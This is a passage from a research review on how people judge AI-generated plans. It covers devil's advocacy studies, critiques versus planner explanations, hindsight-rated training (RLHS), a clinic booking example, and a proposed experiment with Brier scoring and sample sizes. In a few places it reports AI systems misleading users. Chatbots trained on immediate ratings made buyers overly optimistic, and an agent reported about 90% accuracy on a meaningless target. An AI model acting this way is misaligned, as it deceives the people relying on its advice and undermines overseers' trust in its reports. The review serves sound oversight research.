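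*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's. The laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because field studies that, like Mason's, had no comparison could not have shown that devil's advocacy was better.

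Fjermestad also found that the results depended on whether people took part actively or passively. A person reading an AI critique is more like the students who read Schwenk's prepared texts than the groups who argued with each other. The prepared-text experiments are therefore more relevant here, and they tend to favour a critique over a counterplan. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes the evidence on devil's advocacy as mixed and heavily dependent on context, with less research in organizations than in the laboratory.

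### Critics who mean it

A devil's advocate argues against a plan because someone has assigned the role. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the quantity and quality of what this role and sincere disagreement each stimulate. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) argues for sincere dissent to a general audience. Dissent leads the majority to look for more information and consider more alternatives, "regardless of the merit of the dissenting position." The article suggests that people use devil's advocates in the hope of getting these benefits without the conflict and dislike that real dissent causes.

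Even if sincere dissent broadens people's thinking, that helps more with finding plans than with judging them. A mistaken objection may prompt a team to think of a better strategy, but it could also lead an organizer to reject a sound schedule.

Sincere dissent also helps a judge because the objection is itself some evidence of a fault. The same is true of an objection from an AI critic that is free to agree. But people might react differently to such a critic's objections than to a colleague's, and none of these management experiments tested that.

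### Human planners and AI planners

The planners in these experiments were people or scripts without far more expertise than their judges. A business student can follow an argument about debt or advertising and sometimes think of a better one. A person judging a much stronger model's plan may be unable to tell a serious objection from a trivial one, and the experiments provide little evidence about how well a critique would work in that case.

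The participants also received their information in one package. According to Simko, Schweiger and Sandberg noted this limitation in 1989, because real decision-makers have to learn what information they need. A critic who found evidence outside the package might help more than these experiments suggest, but people would then have to check whether the evidence was real.

An AI critic might work better than a human one in one respect. Simko doubts that members of a planning team would willingly attack a plan that top management seems to like, because this could damage their standing. A model has no standing among colleagues to lose, though its developers may have trained it to please the people it advises.

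Simko also criticises the use of business cases because a group can run out of things to discuss in a few hours and never has to deal with the results. Real strategies create new problems, sometimes as a direct result of earlier decisions. For example, if the larger hall forces the organizer to raise ticket prices, the higher price may reduce the attendance that was meant to justify the hall. A critique of the original attendance forecast could miss this, and so could an expert who rated the plan before tickets went on sale.

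## Judging an AI plan by its predicted consequences

The organizer won't know whether booking the larger hall was a good idea until the conference is over, and even then attendance may be misleading, because a rail strike or a famous speaker could change it however good the plan was. An experimenter can immediately mark a verdict on a factual question right or wrong, but to mark a verdict on a plan, they have to wait for the results and then work out how much the plan contributed to them.

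A good plan can still fail when carried out. In He and colleagues' experiment on everyday tasks, the plan for a trip to Japan met every requirement, and about 81% of the people who could not change it trusted it. But when the agent carried out the plan without help, it succeeded only 6% of the time, usually because it picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Although people judged the plan correctly, they did not foresee this outcome. Across the whole experiment, plans with the top quality rating succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 59% for middling ratings and 1.8% for low ones.

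Rejected plans produce no results, so someone who approves some plans and rejects others will eventually learn which approvals were mistakes, but not which rejections were. If a critic kept talking people out of good plans, nobody would see what those plans would have achieved.

### A clinic's new booking system

Suppose a planner proposes that a clinic replace phone booking with an online system that sends reminders by text message. Patients currently miss 12% of appointments and wait an average of nine days for a routine one. The planner makes three predictions about the system's third month and gives a reason for each. A critic then argues against all three predictions.

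| Stated consequence | Probability | Planner's explanation | Critic's attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients miss fewer than 9% of appointments | 80% | At a similar clinic, reminders cut missed appointments by 40% | The clinic has mobile numbers for only 55% of its patients |
| Morning phone calls fall by at least a third | 70% | Most callers want to book or cancel, which they can now do online | Patients may distrust the system and phone to check their bookings |
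| The average wait falls to seven days or less | 60% | Other patients can take a cancelled appointment at once | New appointments go online at 7:00 but the phone line opens at 8:30, so people who phone get what is left |

The judge can check the attack about mobile numbers now by looking at the patient records. If reminders reached everyone and worked as well as at the other clinic, the share of missed appointments would fall to 7.2%. If they reach only 55% of patients, it falls to

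12% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.55) ≈ 9.4%,

which misses the target. The judge needs no expertise in booking systems to see that 80% is too high.

The judge can confirm the opening times, but the attack about them matters more because it reveals that the planner predicted only the average wait. If 80% of patients book online and wait six days while the other 20% phone and wait eleven, the average is seven days, as predicted, but a fifth of the patients wait two days longer than before. A planner honestly defending each consequence it stated might never mention these patients.

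The attack about distrust is speculation. The clinic's records contain no evidence for or against it, and the critic could say the same about any new booking system, though it may still be correct. The critic could make it checkable by citing call records from a clinic that has already switched, or the clinic could try the system with one doctor for a few weeks. Without such evidence, the judge has little reason to move far from 70%.

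A critic can always raise more speculative objections. A judge who took five percentage points off the forecast for each one would go from 70% to 20% after ten of them, however good the plan was. One safeguard is to make the critic give its own probability for each consequence and score those forecasts later, so that exaggerating lowers its score. This wouldn't penalize a critic for overlooking a harm that the planner had also left out.

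### Research ideas rated before and after the work

Research proposals are plans, and experts rate them before anyone has done the work. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such ratings predict how the finished work will be scored. The team recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for projects on language models, 19 written by experts and 24 generated by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the papers, and the team compared these scores with experts' earlier ratings of the ideas alone.

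| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure. Their scores then fell significantly more on every measure, and they ended up scoring lower than the human ideas, though not significantly. For most measures, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

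One reason, judging from the reviewers' comments, is that before the work was done they often assumed the method would succeed. One reviewer called an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" and wrote that it would make a solid paper if the experiments worked. That reviewer was estimating how valuable success would be without estimating how likely it was. Asking for the probability of each stated consequence would separate these two questions.

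Reviewers who saw only the ideas also rarely mentioned missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements or weak experimental design, which reviewers often raised once the ideas had been carried out. A critic could have pointed out some of these faults beforehand, since a missing comparison is visible in a proposal. But Si and colleagues describe no critique or separate explanation to help the reviewers, so the study shows how much room there is for such help but doesn't test whether it would work.

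Scores given after the projects were finished reflect how well someone carried out and wrote up the idea, as well as the idea itself. The researchers also changed about three details of each project on average. In six projects built on AI-generated ideas, they replaced a proposed human evaluation with a cheaper but weaker automatic one, though leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, and the AI that generated some of them is now old. Reviewers gave ratings instead of probabilities, so the study can't show whether those who were 70% sure were right 70% of the time.

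The study does avoid the problem of rejected plans. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, so researchers carried out both poorly rated and highly rated ideas.

### Ratings given after the outcome

Developers often train models on ratings that people give straight after a conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that such a rating depends on the person's forecast of how things will turn out, and that the model can influence the forecast. Let U(s) be how well things go for the person if the true state of the world is s. The person's rating in foresight is roughly

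E[U(s)], with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation.

In hindsight, it is

E[U(s)], with s drawn from a separate simulation of the world.

A misleading conversation can raise the foresight rating by making the person too optimistic, but it can't skew a simulation that doesn't use the conversation as input. Liang and colleagues therefore propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the model.

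A language model gave the ratings in training, but 200 people tested the resulting chatbots. Each person had to choose a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from a chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the rest used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Each person rated their chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated their chatbot again.

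| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regretted the decision | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

(Benefit runs from −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement to 1 for buying the cheapest one that meets it. Buying nothing counts as 0.)

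People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned the outcome. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited from the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but did for the other chatbot. How well a judge's approval indicates a plan's benefit may therefore depend on how developers trained the planner.

The aid in this experiment was the outcome, which a judge doesn't have when deciding on a plan. The outcome was also a fixed fact about a product, so a critic with access to the product details could have told people it straight away. In that respect, the task resembles a debate about a hidden text more than a forecast about a clinic.

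A judge could still see a simulated outcome before approving a plan. The clinic might ask a separate model to simulate a month of bookings. Keeping the planner's arguments out of the simulation would stop them from distorting it, but wouldn't make it accurate. A simulation that tracked only the average wait would miss the same patients the planner missed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real processes with many stages may need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

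### People reviewing agents' plans

The closest test of explaining a plan to people is a small study by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. They asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong. People judged an average of 1.52 out of two plans correctly without help and 1.76 with an explanation (p = .020).

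However, people learned from the explanation whether the plan was right. One explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a particular ball to its destination. This is an accurate critique written with knowledge of the answer, not the planner's own case for its plan. The result suggests that people benefit from a correct verdict that names a specific fault, though they still misjudged 12% of the plans.

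In another condition, people could pick a step and have the model rewrite the plan from there. On average, they judged only 1.38 out of two plans correctly, and their trust in the planner rose slightly, although neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the model would correct itself.

Editing a plan by hand had mixed effects in the experiment by He and colleagues. About half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps, with a list of the agent's possible actions to help them. Their edits improved the plan that had combined two currency transactions, raising the agent's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But they also made good plans worse. In the alarm-setting task, the agent working without supervision succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% with the edited ones. Participants were right about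 which plans to trust about half the time, whether or not they could edit them.

Editing is nevertheless close to how some professionals work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who draft plans with their agents before work begins. A critique might help these developers more than it helps a judge who can only accept or reject a plan, because they can fix the faults it reveals.

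Explanations can also make people doubt good decisions. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) analysed responses from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants read either a full list of the system's reasons for an action, a shorter account of why it chose that action over another, or no explanation. Neither type of explanation significantly increased trust. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full list were less inclined to believe the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff considers the systems trustworthy, so this loss of confidence would be a mistake, but he did not test whether people could tell good decisions from bad ones.

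In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), participants liked comparing a plan with an alternative but wanted more detail about why the planner had chosen each action. Their satisfaction doesn't show that they judged plans any better.

People can misjudge a plan even after the agent has carried it out. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

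A predicted consequence helps a judge only if it measures something the judge cares about. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. Fifteen produced a trained model, and 11 of those models predicted a substitute made from the same data they used as input. When the researchers gave the task to an agent alone, it made the same mistake and reported an accuracy of about 90% or more. A planner who had predicted "at least 90% accuracy" would have been right, but the figure wouldn't have shown whether the model could predict who would leave.

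### The missing comparison

No published human experiment seems to compare a planner's explanation with an opposing critique of the plan's stated consequences, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. The closest studies each differ in an important way. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) tests synthetic plans against sampled counter-plans and finds that this changes which plans look best, but it is an offline benchmark. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) examines an assistant that gives a supporting explanation when a person's trust is low and a counter-explanation when it is high, but the person is answering questions rather than judging a plan. The strategy experiments used people or scripts as planners. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used model judges and leaves open whether a critic would help where no program can check the answer.

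An experiment to fill this gap could assign people at random to five groups.

| Group | What the judge reads besides the plan | Words of argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan only | Nothing | 0 |
| Self-explanation | The planner's reasons for each stated consequence | 300 |
| Long self-explanation | The same, with more detail | 600 |
| Critique | A critic's objections to the stated consequences | 300 |
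| Both | The self-explanation and the critique | 600 |

The long self-explanation controls for the amount of reading. People who read both the self-explanation and the critique read twice as much as people who read only the short self-explanation, and might judge better for that reason alone. The critic should be allowed to report that it found no serious fault. Neither the planner nor the critic should have access to the plan's outcome.

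The plans need outcomes that don't depend on the judges' verdicts. Recorded plans are realistic, but somebody usually approved them first, so they are probably better than the plans a judge would normally see. Their results must also be too recent for the models to have read about them. Simulated tasks avoid both problems, because researchers can run every plan many times, including the ones that judges reject. But simulations contain only the harms that someone built into them. Researchers could use both kinds of plan and check whether the results agree.

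*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) provides an example of the questions human judges might answer. People compare two plans for repairing damage done by a computer agent, including how likely each is to succeed. Researchers could score those predictions by running both plans.

The experiment also needs to show what happens without any plan, since missed appointments might fall anyway. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Default Trap*, though without human judges. They ran 40 simulated tasks under two plans and under no plan, repeating each combination three times with three models. Success with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one, depending on the model, the plan and the type of task. None of the differences on customer-service tasks was clearly distinguishable from zero. In the proposed experiment, researchers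 could call a plan sound if it did better on average than no plan, counting harms that the planner never mentioned.

Judges would first accept or reject the plan and name any important consequence it left out. They would then give probabilities for a list of possible consequences. If they saw the list first, a question about the wait for patients who phone would alert every group to the omission and hide one of the main benefits a critique might have.

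### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score of a set of n forecasts is

(1/n) × Σ (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the judge gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the clinic adopts the booking system. Patients miss 9.4% of appointments, morning calls fall by 40% and the average wait drops to seven days. One judge had read only the self-explanation and accepted the planner's probabilities. Another had read the critique, checked the mobile numbers and lowered two of the forecasts.

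| Stated consequence | Happened? | Forecast after self-explanation | Squared error | Forecast after critique | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 9% of appointments missed | No | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Calls down by at least a third | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Average wait of seven days or less | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | | 0.16 |

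The judge with the critique had the better (lower) score. The checkable objection reduced that judge's squared error by 0.48, while the speculative one increased it by 0.07. The objection about opening times didn't affect the score because nobody had made a forecast for patients who phone. The experiment therefore also needs the judge's verdict on the whole plan and a record of the omissions each judge noticed.

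A single plan can't show which judge is the better forecaster. If an event has a true probability q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

When an outcome's true probability q is 0.7, a perfect forecast gets an average Brier score of 0.21 and an overconfident forecast of 0.9 averages 0.25, where lower is better. Most of the score comes from randomness in the outcome, not from forecast error. With simulated plans, researchers can estimate q from repeated runs and compare the forecasts with it directly.

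### How many judgments the experiment needs

Suppose people judge 60% of plans correctly with one aid and 70% with another. The number of judgments needed in each group to detect this is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353.

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would need about 1,765 people in total if each person judged one plan. Testing all ten pairs of groups, with a correction for the number of tests, would require about 600 people per group.

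Most existing experiments are far smaller. He et al. calculated that they needed 244 participants in four groups to detect a moderate effect. With one judgment per person, groups of 61 are large enough to reliably detect a rise from 60% only if it reaches about 82%.

Asking each person to judge several plans saves on recruitment but requires more judgments in total, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If each person judges m plans and the correlation between their verdicts is ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of

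1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each person judges ten plans and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 670 judgments, or 67 to 68 people.

Reusing plans causes a similar problem. In the study of research ideas, Si and colleagues found that human ideas scored significantly higher for effectiveness than AI ideas (p = .01) when they treated all 181 reviews of the finished papers as independent. The difference was no longer significant (p = .27) when they averaged the reviews of each idea and compared the 43 ideas, although they also changed from a one-sided to a two-sided test.

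More judges can't make up for too few plans, because an aid will probably help with some plans more than others. If its benefit varies across plans with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an experiment would need at least 32 plans to reliably detect an average benefit of ten points, even with unlimited judges. With 100 plans, roughly five independent judgments per plan in each group would be enough.
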